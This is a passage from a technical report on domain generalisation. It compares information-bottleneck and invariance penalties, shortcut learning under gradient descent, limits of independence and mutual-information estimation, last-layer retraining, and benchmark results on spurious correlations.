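An entropy penalty handles the third case. In the small example, with 90% agreement, the pair of features has 1.469 bits of entropy and each feature alone has 1 bit. Only the invariant feature has both the lower entropy and zero error. For the general theorem, Ahuja's team assume that the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent, bounded noise with mean zero. A classifier that uses the spurious features adds that noise to its output, which raises the output's entropy without improving any prediction. Minimising entropy among the classifiers with the lowest error therefore removes the spurious features, and for fully informative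 features this works with ERM as well as with IRM.

Compression cannot replace invariance when the invariant features are only partially informative about the label. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of two fair bits, flipped by noise a quarter of the time, and a spurious bit agrees with the label 90% of the time. The two invariant bits have an entropy of 2 bits and provide 0.189 bits of information about the label, whereas the spurious bit has an entropy of 1 bit and provides 0.531 bits. Compression therefore keeps the spurious bit, which invariance can reject if the bit's agreement with the label varies between environments.

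Some problems need both penalties at once. For example, if one spurious feature is a noisy copy of the label and another is a noisy copy of the invariant feature, the invariance penalty excludes the first and the entropy penalty excludes the second.

The entropy is difficult to estimate, so Ahuja and colleagues penalise the variance of a layer's output instead. A normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given variance, so a small variance guarantees a small entropy. They add the variance term to the usual loss (IB-ERM) or to IRM's loss, which includes a gradient penalty (IB-IRM). The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

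| Dataset | Invariant features | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten coloured digits, labels without noise | Full | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Original coloured digits | Partial | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Camera traps | Full (assumed) | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO photographs | Full (assumed) | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The first two rows follow the theory. On the original digits, the variance penalty alone does no better than guessing, and nearly all the improvement comes from the IRM penalty. On the two sets of photographs, IB-ERM does better than IB-IRM, the combination that should be safe in both cases. IB-IRM shows the same weakness on a synthetic version of the cow-and-camel problem. With three training environments it reduced the error to zero, but with six it had an error of 43%, compared with 2% for IB-ERM. Ahuja's team attribute the COCO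 result to the tuning of the two penalty strengths. That explanation is plausible, but it also points to a real drawback, because a user has no test data from the new environment to tune them on.

The penalty can also speed up learning. In the two-feature example, gradient descent on an exponential loss eventually learns to ignore the spurious feature without the penalty, but very slowly. With an average agreement of 90% and one choice of penalty, the spurious weight falls to 0.1% of the invariant weight. After the same amount of time, ordinary training still leaves it at 9% or more.

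### Penalising what varies within a class

Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features*, add a different penalty, H(R|Y), to IRM's loss. For a deterministic representation this equals I(X;R|Y), so the method is IRM with a conditional bottleneck. The penalty is meant to filter out features that look invariant in the training environments but change later, such as a background shared by all the cows in the training data.

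Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The true invariant features and the spurious ones are independent given the label.
- The invariant features have the lower entropy given the label.
- The learned feature is a weighted sum aZ + bS of an invariant feature Z and a spurious one S, all with variance 1 given the label.
- The invariance method returns such a sum whatever limit one sets on H(R|Y).

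The first and third assumptions imply a² + b² = 1. By a known inequality for sums of independent variables, the entropy of the sum, given the label, is at least a² times that of Z plus b² times that of S. By the second assumption, this lower bound is smallest when b = 0, so a tight enough limit on H(R|Y) leaves only the invariant feature.

The second assumption decides the outcome, and the usual coloured digits violate it. Given the label, the digit has 0.811 bits of entropy and the colour has 0.469, so the penalty favours the colour. In the ten-class version, the label determines the digit and the assumption holds. The results are consistent with this. The method reached 85.7% accuracy on the ten-class data, where the best competitor reached 71.8%, but only 17.5% on the original data. Nguyen and colleagues attribute their success on the ten-class data to the conditional independence of digit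 and colour, but this also holds in the original data, where the method failed.

The table from Nguyen's team also lists 16.5% for IRM and 18.4% for IB-IRM on the original digits. It credits both figures to the paper by Ahuja's team, but that paper's main results are 67.0% and 67.7%. For their own method, Nguyen's team chose settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. Models that use the colour score highest on that data, so this tuning favours models that fail at test.

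*Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* takes a similar approach. When there are too few environments to expose every spurious feature, it looks for the features with the least capacity among those that satisfy IRM's objective. It enforces both requirements with variational bounds on mutual information instead of the gradient penalty, which the paper describes as suited only to linear classifiers. It therefore penalises dependence on the environment and the total information kept about the input, whereas Nguyen's team penalise only the part of that information that varies within a class. Both methods work only if the spurious feature fails the invariance test or incurs a larger penalty than the stable one.

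### When one representation can serve every domain

*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) starts from what a representation needs in order to work everywhere, rather than from what compression does, and then looks for a penalty that enforces it. It supposes that someone trains a predictor from R on a single environment, or *domain*, with unlimited data. If several predictors do equally well on that domain, an adversary picks the one that does worst on the target domain. A representation is optimal if it has the lowest expected loss in this setup.

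They assume that the best prediction for a given input is the same in every domain where the input occurs. Under log loss this means no concept shift. They also assume that every domain gives rise to the same set of best predictions, since otherwise a single domain could not teach all of them. Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 says that a representation is optimal if and only if

1. it allows the lowest possible loss across all domains, and
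2. its support is the same in every domain.

Such representations exist, and a predictor trained on them in one domain does as well in any other domain as the best predictor that uses the full input.

In the earlier case, every training digit is red and every test digit is green. If the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in both domains, a representation that keeps only the digit meets both conditions. The full picture fails the second condition because no picture occurs in both domains. A constant representation meets the second condition but fails the first. The theorem does not apply to the standard coloured digits because they have concept shift.

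Matching supports is a much weaker requirement than matching distributions. If the input is just the digit, and low digits make up 60% of one domain and 20% of another, equally common domain, the digit carries 0.125 bits about an example's domain. Requiring I(R;E) = 0 would rule out the digit as a representation, although it is optimal by Theorem 1.

Supports are hard to control by gradient descent, however, so Ruan and colleagues use stronger penalties instead, which they call *domain bottlenecks*. One penalises I(R;E), the information R carries about the domain, and estimates it by comparing each example's representation with the others in the batch, which avoids training a separate adversary. The other penalises H(R), which is at least as large as I(R;E) and can be computed without domain labels. The second penalty gives the plain bottleneck a new justification. With no concept shift,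 information that doesn't help predict the label can only make domains look different, so discarding it is safe.

The first condition refers to every domain, including the target, and Proposition 1 shows that this is unavoidable. For any representation chosen from the source alone, and for each target outside the source's support on which it beats a constant, there are many on which it is strictly worse. In an experiment on the PACS image collection, which has four domains, they let the representation learn from all four and then from only three. The average worst-case log likelihood on the target was −0.8 in the first case and −4.2 in the second. (Zero is perfect.)

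Unlabelled examples can also provide the knowledge of the target. Ruan's team prove that they suffice if each comes with an *augmentation*, a second view of the input that preserves what matters for the label and looks the same whichever domain the input came from. Text captions nearly meet this condition, because a photograph and a sketch of a dog get similar captions. The team offer this as one reason why CLIP, a 2021 model trained to match images with their captions, is robust. In their tests, adding the domain bottleneck to a CLIP model raised accuracy from 93.7% to 94.9% on PACS. On camera-trap pictures, accuracy rose from 36.9% to 40.6%, but an ordinarily trained network reached 53.0%. They suggest that CLIP's training data contained few such pictures, in which case the captions could not have provided the knowledge of the target.

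### Variants from 2026

Three papers from 2026 replace or refine the single penalty on information. None of their methods is proved to work against a spurious correlation, and the last paper shows that its own objective does not.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, object that a single price treats all information alike. They group the labels into conditions C and split the budget:

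I(X;R) = I(R;C) + I(X;R|C).

The first part is information that distinguishes the conditions, and the second is information about variation within them, such as differences between patients with the same diagnosis. Encoders with the same total can split it differently between the two parts, as the colour and the digit do in the table above. The method therefore applies two KL penalties, one with a common reference distribution and one with a separate reference for each condition. The second penalty equals I(X;R|C) plus a term for the mismatch between the reference and the actual distribution.

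If a nuisance N reaches R only through the input, then I(R;N|C) ≤ I(X;R|C). Unlike the bound of Achille and Soatto, this doesn't require the nuisance to be independent of the label, but it limits only the nuisance information that the label doesn't already explain. When each label is its own condition, a colour that agrees with the label 90% of the time contributes 0.469 bits to the penalty. At 99% agreement it contributes 0.081 bits, and at 100% it contributes nothing. The penalty on the colour therefore weakens as the training data become more misleading. Zhang and colleagues present their main theorem as a bound on what the two penalties control, not as a guarantee of better accuracy, and report the clearest gains in classification with little data.

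In *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) worry that uniform compression removes weak but useful features together with the noise. They train two encoders, one for the task and one for noise, and a discriminator to distinguish matching pairs of outputs from shuffled ones. The encoders learn to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable, which pushes the mutual information between their outputs towards zero. The noise encoder must also help predict the label, since otherwise it could satisfy the independence requirement by outputting random numbers. Later layers search the noise output for useful features that the first layer missed. In composite cement design, where data are scarce, the method explained about 90% of the variance for unseen formulations.

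The underlying model assumes that the target depends on the task features and not on the noise. Independence between the two outputs doesn't ensure that the task output contains the task features and the noise output contains the noise. In the coloured-digit training data, let the task output be the colour and the noise output be whether the digit agrees with it. The digit agrees with red as often as with green, so the outputs are independent, and together they determine the whole input. The discriminator therefore detects no dependence, and the colour is the best one-bit predictor of the target. The intended split into digit and colour has 0.119 bits of mutual information, so it incurs a penalty.

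*Maximal coding rate reduction* scores the geometry of a representation. The *coding rate* approximates how many bits it takes to describe a set of feature vectors to a precision ε. The objective is the rate for the whole dataset minus the average rate within classes, so it rewards representations that spread out overall but keep each class compact. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, calculate the objective exactly for two equally common classes and a binary feature that disagrees with the label with probability δ. If the feature's two values map to perpendicular unit vectors, the score is

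log₂(1 + a/2) − ½ log₂(1 + a) − ½ log₂[1 + a²δ(1 − δ)/(1 + a)], with a = 2/ε².

At ε = 0.5, a perfectly stable feature scores 0.737 bits, and a background cue that is right 99% of the time scores 0.688. If the cue reverses at test, its score stays at 0.688, because δ and 1 − δ give the same value, but the classifier's error rises from 1% to 99%. For the coloured digits, the colour scores 0.380 and the digit 0.126, so this objective ranks them in the same order as mutual information does.

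As δ approaches zero, the cue's score comes arbitrarily close to the optimum while its error after a reversal approaches 100%. Zhou's team note that if every combination of the two features occurs in training, the exact optimum makes no errors at test. The failure therefore concerns nearly optimal representations, and the result does not establish whether gradient descent finds them. Requiring invariance does not prevent the failure either. The requirement is that one linear transformation of the features be optimal in every training environment, and the cue meets it because keeping its two values perpendicular is optimal whichever label each value stands for.

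They show that it would help to limit how much the distribution of R within each class changes between environments. If label frequencies are fixed, any classifier's error then changes by at most the average of those changes, measured in total variation. Such a limit is an approximate form of the separation criterion, and the coding rate cannot provide it.

### What compression and blocking discard

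Puli and colleagues compare uncorrelating representations by whether one blocks another, meaning that the second adds no information about the label once the first and the nuisance are known. This criterion does not depend on the size of the representations. When the full input is uncorrelating, it is maximally blocking, however much irrelevant detail it contains. For example, adding a hundred random black or white pixels to each coloured digit raises the image's entropy by 100 bits but leaves it maximally blocking. The extra detail does no harm with unlimited data, but a network can memorise it when the sample is finite.

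If the full input is uncorrelating, the vector of label probabilities p⊥(Y|X), which is a function of the input, is also uncorrelating and just as informative about the label. Any excess information that does not affect this vector can therefore be discarded safely. In the earlier example, the feature b is reliable only when the nuisance is negative and useless otherwise. Dropping b when it is useless reduces the representation from four values to three. The sign of the nuisance must be kept because it determines whether b is reliable.

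A positive penalty per bit may discard the sign as well. Suppose the nuisance is negative 90% of the time under p⊥. At β = 0.2, the bottleneck objective is 0.796 for the three-valued representation and 0.784 for b alone, so minimizing it selects b alone. The sign is needed too rarely to offset the penalty for encoding it. But b alone is not uncorrelating, as shown earlier. With these frequencies, the loss of its p⊥ predictor rises to 1.53 bits where the nuisance is almost never negative, compared with 1 bit for guessing. Training under p⊥ is therefore not enough to make compression safe. Representations must first satisfy I(Y;N|R) = 0, and compression can then be used to select among those that do.

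## How far information criteria predict measured performance

The examples so far used distributions known exactly. With real data, an analyst has to judge from a sample whether a condition such as I(Y;N|R) = 0 holds. Even if the condition holds, the trained network may not be the predictor the theory describes, and its users may measure its performance by accuracy instead of log loss.

### Testing independence from a sample

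Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no general test of I(Y;N|R) = 0 can work if R is continuous. Suppose a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which Y and N are independent given R. By their Theorem 2, the test also reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which they are dependent given R, whatever the sample size.

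A representation R that isn't uncorrelating becomes uncorrelating if we change each of its values in a distant decimal place so that the new digits encode the nuisance N. The values hardly move, but N can now be read from R, which is enough to meet the definition. There are too many possible codes for any test to check them all.

The theorem still applies when Y and N are discrete, so it covers the sufficiency criterion, I(Y;E|R) = 0. It doesn't cover criteria that condition on a discrete variable. For the separation criterion, I(E;R|Y) = 0, an analyst can split the data by label and run an ordinary independence test within each part. A permutation test, for example, shuffles the environment labels many times and checks whether dependence is stronger in the real data than in the shuffled data. As shown earlier, joint independence from the nuisance reduces to a condition of the same form on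 the training data. This stricter requirement therefore has valid tests, while the uncorrelating condition doesn't, which is another reason to penalise joint dependence as NuRD does. These tests can still have little power to detect some forms of dependence.

The problem also disappears if R takes only a few values. With 1,000 coloured digits from each environment, the change in the colour's agreement from 80% to 90% is more than six standard errors. Rounding a continuous R to a few values makes such a test possible, but the result applies only to the rounded representation. Rounding may also remove information about the nuisance, which can make an uncorrelating representation fail, as in the earlier example of the mark and the scanner.

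Shah and Peters propose a test that relies on a smoothness assumption instead. It regresses the label Y and the nuisance N separately on R, multiplies the two residuals for each example, and checks whether the products average to zero. The test is valid if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. It misses dependence when the covariance of the residuals averages to zero over R. For example, if Y and N are independent fair coin flips and R records whether they agree, then N determines Y given R, so I(Y;N|R) is 1 bit. But the residuals have a positive covariance when the coins agree and an equally large negative one when they disagree, so the products average to zero.

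### Estimating how much information there is

Sample size also limits how large a reliable lower bound on mutual information can be. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) consider any method that computes a lower bound from n ≥ 50 samples and is correct with 99% probability for every distribution. With probability at least 96%, the bound it gives is at most 2 ln n + 5 nats, even if the true mutual information is far larger. For a million samples, this limit is about 47 bits.

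Rare events cause this. In a version of the theorem for KL divergence, one knows p and wants a lower bound on KL(p‖q) from n samples of q. Mix a small share of p into q:

q̃ = (1 − 1/n) q + (1/n) p.

Since q̃ is at least p/n everywhere, KL(p‖q̃) is at most ln n. But with probability at least ¼, a sample of n draws from q̃ contains nothing from the added part and looks exactly like a sample from q. So a method that is reliable for q̃ must usually output at most ln n for q too, even if KL(p‖q) is far larger. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit in terms of sample size, which must grow exponentially with the amount of information to be certified.

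With two classes, I(Y;R) can't exceed 1 bit, so the ceiling doesn't matter for it. The ceiling does matter for the compression penalty I(X;R), because an image representation can easily keep hundreds of bits, and certifying even 100 bits would take about 90 trillion examples.

Bounding the critic's output between 0 and F nats avoids the worst instability by limiting how much a rare example can affect the average, but it also means the estimate cannot exceed F.

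For choosing representations, the direction of the bound may be a bigger problem than its size. A lower bound on I(Y,R;N) that is clearly above zero shows that R fails joint independence, but only an upper bound near zero could show that R passes. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating mutual information as the difference between two entropies, each estimated by a trained model's log loss. They report realistic estimates of large values, but the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The earlier estimate of I(Y;E|R), from one predictor that sees the environment and one that doesn't, is also a difference between two log losses, so it isn't a bound either.

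### When training passes over a perfect feature

Knowing every information quantity exactly would still not be enough to predict what a network learns. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks where a stable feature completely determines the label, as the bird does in a bird photograph. In these tasks, the input leaves no uncertainty about the label, there is no concept shift, and the whole input is uncorrelating. By every criterion in this report, ordinary training on unlimited data should succeed.

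In their experiment, a linear model has 300 input features and 1,000 training examples. One feature is the label, +1 or −1. Another is a *shortcut*, their word for a spurious feature, with a value of +10 or −10. Its sign matches the label 90% of the time in training and 10% at test. The other 298 are random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model had a training loss of about one billionth and classified every training example correctly, but it was right on fewer than 40% of test examples.

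The explanation depends on each example's *margin*, which is the model's output multiplied by the label. The margin is positive when the prediction is right, and larger when the model is more confident in that prediction. Because the log loss keeps falling as margins grow, gradient descent keeps enlarging a linear model's weights after the model classifies all its training examples correctly. The direction of the weights approaches that of the *max-margin* classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among all classifiers with a margin of at least 1 on every training example.

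In an example small enough to solve by hand, the shortcut agrees with the label in nine of ten training pictures. Each picture also has its own detail, a feature equal to 3 in that picture and 0 in the others. Using the stable feature alone requires a weight of 1, so the squared weights sum to 1. The max-margin classifier reduces this sum to 0.289 by putting a tiny weight on the large shortcut and memorising the exception through its detail. The table shows which features produce the margins, and what happens if the shortcut's values shrink to +1 and −1.

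| Contribution to the margin | Shortcut of size 10 | Shortcut of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 0.289 | 0.424 |
| Shortcut, where it agrees with the label | 0.564 | 0.242 |
| Own detail, in the nine ordinary pictures | 0.147 | 0.333 |
| Own detail, in the exception | 1.275 | 0.818 |
| Margin on a new picture where the shortcut misleads | −0.275 | 0.182 |

The classifier gives no weight to the details of new pictures, so only the first two rows affect how it classifies them. It is wrong whenever the shortcut is wrong if the shortcut is large, but always right if the shortcut is small. Dividing a feature by ten is reversible, so it leaves entropy and mutual information unchanged, but here it raises test accuracy from 10% to 100%.

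In the experiment with 300 features, a model can use the noise instead of the details to memorise exceptions, because random vectors in many dimensions barely overlap. Puli and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the shortcut outweighs the stable feature if exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise features. This can happen even with fewer features than examples. In the two-feature example from Ahuja's team, gradient descent slowly learned to ignore the spurious feature, but that example contained no noise that a model could use to memorise exceptions.

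A classifier that relies on the shortcut has larger margins on examples where the shortcut is right. The proposed remedy is a loss that favours equal margins, such as one with a penalty on the squared output. This penalty raised accuracy on the worst combination of label and nuisance from 70.8% to 80.5% for waterbirds, and from 72.8% to 81.4% for hair colour in celebrity photographs, where gender is the nuisance. These figures are averages of only two runs. Training with the penalty doesn't require a recorded nuisance, but the argument for it assumes that the stable feature always predicts the label correctly. In the usual coloured-digit example, the digit is right only 75% of the time, so equal margins would not be a sensible aim.

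Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, also argues that strongly penalizing large weights keeps a model's error on new domains close to its training error, even with few examples. The bound has one term that shrinks as the sample grows and another equal to 2√2 · M times the average distance between source and target distributions, where M is the largest possible loss and the distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence in nats. For the coloured digits, the second term is 1.72 when the loss is the error rate, which can't change by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative however large the sample. The first term is also doubtful, because a step in the proof of Theorem 2 multiplies the permitted error by the total number of examples without changing the average that the theorem is about. In the ten-picture example, the classifier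 with the smallest weights is the one that relies on the shortcut.

### The same representation with a different last layer

The last layer of a network is usually a linear predictor, and its input is the representation. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks in the ordinary way, then replaced the last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal numbers of each combination of label and nuisance. They left the representation unchanged.

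They tested the method on waterbirds, celebrity hair colour and two text tasks. The first text task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the nuisance is the presence of words such as "never". The second is to detect toxic comments, and the nuisance is the mention of groups such as women or Muslims. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the combination of label and nuisance where it is least accurate. The average column weights each group by its share of the training data.

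| Task | Worst group, original layer | Worst group, new layer | Average, original layer | Average, new layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Contradiction | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

I(Y;R) is the same for both layers on any given distribution, so it can't explain these differences. In terms of the earlier split of test error, the lost information stayed fixed and the latent error fell. Label and nuisance are independent in the balanced set, so the new layer approximates the p⊥ predictor. Its average is lower because it ignores a correlation that still held in the training data. The criteria thus describe what a representation allows a suitable predictor to do, but ordinary training may not produce such a predictor.

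How much useful information ordinary training leaves in the representation depends on the task. In one experiment, the upper half of each image showed a 0 or a 1, which predicted the label perfectly in training, and the lower half showed a harder picture that also determined the label. The original networks were always wrong on the worst group. When the lower half was another digit or an item of clothing, a new layer still recovered the label with high accuracy. When it was a photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to learn than the digit, recovery was poor unless the training data included a few images whose upper digit did not match the label.

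Later studies reported gains from retraining the last layer even on held-out data as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, checked this by varying the balance of the training and held-out sets separately. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced. On waterbirds and toxic comments, the worst-group accuracy of retrained networks had a correlation above 0.9 with that of networks trained from the start with the same balance. The data used to retrain the last layer therefore explain most of the effect.

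The measurements also count against a simple version of the margin explanation. The smallest margin in a group of held-out examples correlated only weakly with test accuracy on that group, with coefficients from −0.14 to 0.53. The retrained layers were still far from the max-margin solution after ten times the usual training, so a theorem about where gradient descent converges may apply poorly to a network whose training stops long before that point.

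*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes last-layer retraining as the state of the art for robustness to subpopulation shifts. However, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that models retrained this way on medical data could do better on the worst group and still be susceptible to spurious correlations.

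### Log loss and accuracy can disagree

The theory ranks representations by log loss, but most experiments report accuracy. These measures can rank representations differently even without distribution shift. In the scanner example, the pair (mark, scanner) determines the diagnosis for half of the patients and gives no information about the rest. Its log loss is 0.5 bits and its accuracy is 75%. A blood test that is right for 80% of patients is more accurate but has a higher log loss, 0.722 bits. The pair is more useful if doctors can send the undecided patients for another test, but the blood test leads to fewer mistakes if they have to decide at once.

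Under a shift, the disagreement extends to the central guarantee for uncorrelating representations. Suppose half of all patients are sick, and two clinics use different tests. Clinic A's test detects 20% of the sick, and clinic B's test clears 20% of the healthy. All other patients get an inconclusive result, so neither test is ever wrong. The representation R records the result and the clinic, which is the nuisance, so R is uncorrelating.

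Under p⊥, a patient with an inconclusive result is sick with probability 0.444 at clinic A and 0.556 at clinic B. The p⊥ predictor therefore classifies inconclusive patients at A as healthy and those at B as sick. If 99% of the sick go to A and 99% of the healthy go to B in the test data, these predictions are nearly always wrong.

| Representation | Log loss at test | Accuracy at test |
|---|---|---|
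| Clinic and result | 0.935 bits | 20.8% |
| Nothing | 1 bit | 50% |

The log loss is still better than guessing, consistent with Lemma 1, because the predictor was never confident in its mistakes and was certain about the patients whose test was conclusive. A mistake made at 55.6% confidence lowers accuracy as much as any other, so accuracy is much worse with the representation than without it. Joint independence prevents this by keeping accuracy the same on every member of the family.

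### What the benchmarks have found

*DomainBed*, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2021, is a common test of these methods. A model trains on all but one of a dataset's domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and is tested on the one left out. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed compared 14 algorithms on seven image datasets and showed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

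Recent tables don't show a consistent advantage for the invariance methods either. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 83.8% for ERM and 81.1% for IRM, along with 81.4% for MMD and 83.5% for CORAL, which both match feature distributions across domains. Fishr, which matches the variance of the gradients instead, has 85.5%, so some forms of invariance do help there. On another collection, VLCS, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists 78.5% for IRM and 77.5% for ERM. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) calls CORAL the strongest method for learning invariance across domains, but reports that averaging the weights or predictions of many trained models generally gives the best results. That approach uses no information criterion, but it requires training all of those models (18 in this case).

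Ahuja's team reported 56.4% on camera traps for their bottleneck method, IB-ERM, and 49.8% for ERM. The 56.4% is almost certainly the result for one location, although *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists it as an average over four. The 49.8% equals the standard ERM result for that location, and the paper's own rerun of IB-ERM gave 56.5% there. Over all four locations, the rerun gave 50.3% for IB-ERM and 49.0% for ERM. On pictures of household and office objects, IB-ERM scored lower than ERM, at 65.6% against 67.1%.

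Pretraining can matter more than the choice of objective. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that its method beats the alternatives when trained on top of a fixed pretrained network. But when the whole network was fine-tuned and photographs were the held-out domain, the new method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. The network was a ResNet18, which is tiny by current standards, but it had already learned from ImageNet's large collection of similar photographs, so there was little left for any objective to improve. Pretraining on much more data doesn't remove every difficulty, as CLIP's poor results on camera traps showed earlier.

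These ties are weak evidence against the criteria. The datasets mainly change how things look (a sketch of a dog is still labelled as a dog), so they may contain little of the concept shift that the criteria address. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* cites a later benchmark, NICO++, in which separate measurements of covariate and concept shift showed that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range. On the coloured digits, where concept shift dominates, a suitable criterion makes a very large difference.

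### Choosing a model without test data

Every penalty has a strength to set, and training produces many versions of a model. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) follows the usual practice of choosing the version that does best on held-out data from the training domains. On the coloured digits, this favours models that rely on colour.

Experiments by Puli and colleagues (2023) show how much the rule for selecting models can matter. They selected models by worst-group accuracy when the validation data had nuisance labels, and by average accuracy over the classes when it did not. On hair colour, changing only the selection rule lowered the worst-group score of ordinary training from 72.8% with nuisance labels to 57.5% without. Just Train Twice, which uses an initial model to find examples that break the spurious correlation and gives them more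 weight, fell from 75.2% to 53.3%, going from slightly better than ordinary training to slightly worse. The best of the margin-based losses fell from 82.8% to 76.7%.

*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) also studies checkpoint selection, using 540 training runs with 51 checkpoints each. It compares selection rules by accuracy, calibration and log loss on the unseen domain, so a rule that improves only one of these measures doesn't automatically count as better.

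### Using differences between domains

All the invariance methods look for one rule that holds everywhere. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, consider problems where the label's relationship with the relevant features itself changes between domains, so that I(Y;E|R) is positive even for the best features. Their method, LADDER, works as follows:

1. It trains one encoder for content that predicts the label and another for style, such as a camera location's lighting and vegetation.
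2. It freezes both encoders and fits a separate classifier on the content for each training domain.
3. For a new domain, it compares the distribution of styles in unlabelled inputs with that of each training domain.
4. It averages the outputs of the classifiers from the nearest domains, giving closer ones more weight.

This works if domains with similar styles have similar rules, which unlabelled data can't confirm, as the coloured digits showed. It also requires many domains. The theoretical bound on the estimated rule's error contains the term (K/E)^(1/d). Here E is the number of training domains, K is the number averaged, and d is the number of dimensions in which styles vary. For fixed K, halving this term takes four times as many domains if d is 2 and 64 times as many if d is 6.

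The tests used satellite images, grouped by year, of 62 types of land use and camera-trap pictures, grouped by location, of 182 species. *Macro F1* combines missed animals and false alarms into a score for each species, then averages the scores so that rare species count as much as common ones. ARM-CML is an existing method that also adapts to unlabelled test inputs.

| Method | Satellite, accuracy | Camera traps, accuracy | Camera traps, macro F1 |
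|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7% | 42.3% | 11.2% |
| IRM | 46.7% | 34.6% | 6.2% |
| ARM-CML | 47.9% | 54.1% | 14.7% |
| LADDER, all domains weighted equally | 49.7% | 44.4% | 4.5% |
| LADDER | 50.2% | 61.7% | 11.6% |

On the satellite images, equal weights account for 3.0 points of LADDER's 3.5-point gain over ERM, so comparing styles adds little, but on the camera traps comparing styles adds 17 points of accuracy. ERM and IRM had no access to the unlabelled test inputs, so ARM-CML is a fairer baseline. LADDER beats ARM-CML by almost 8 points in accuracy but trails it by 3 in macro F1, so the better method depends on whether rare species should count as much as common ones.
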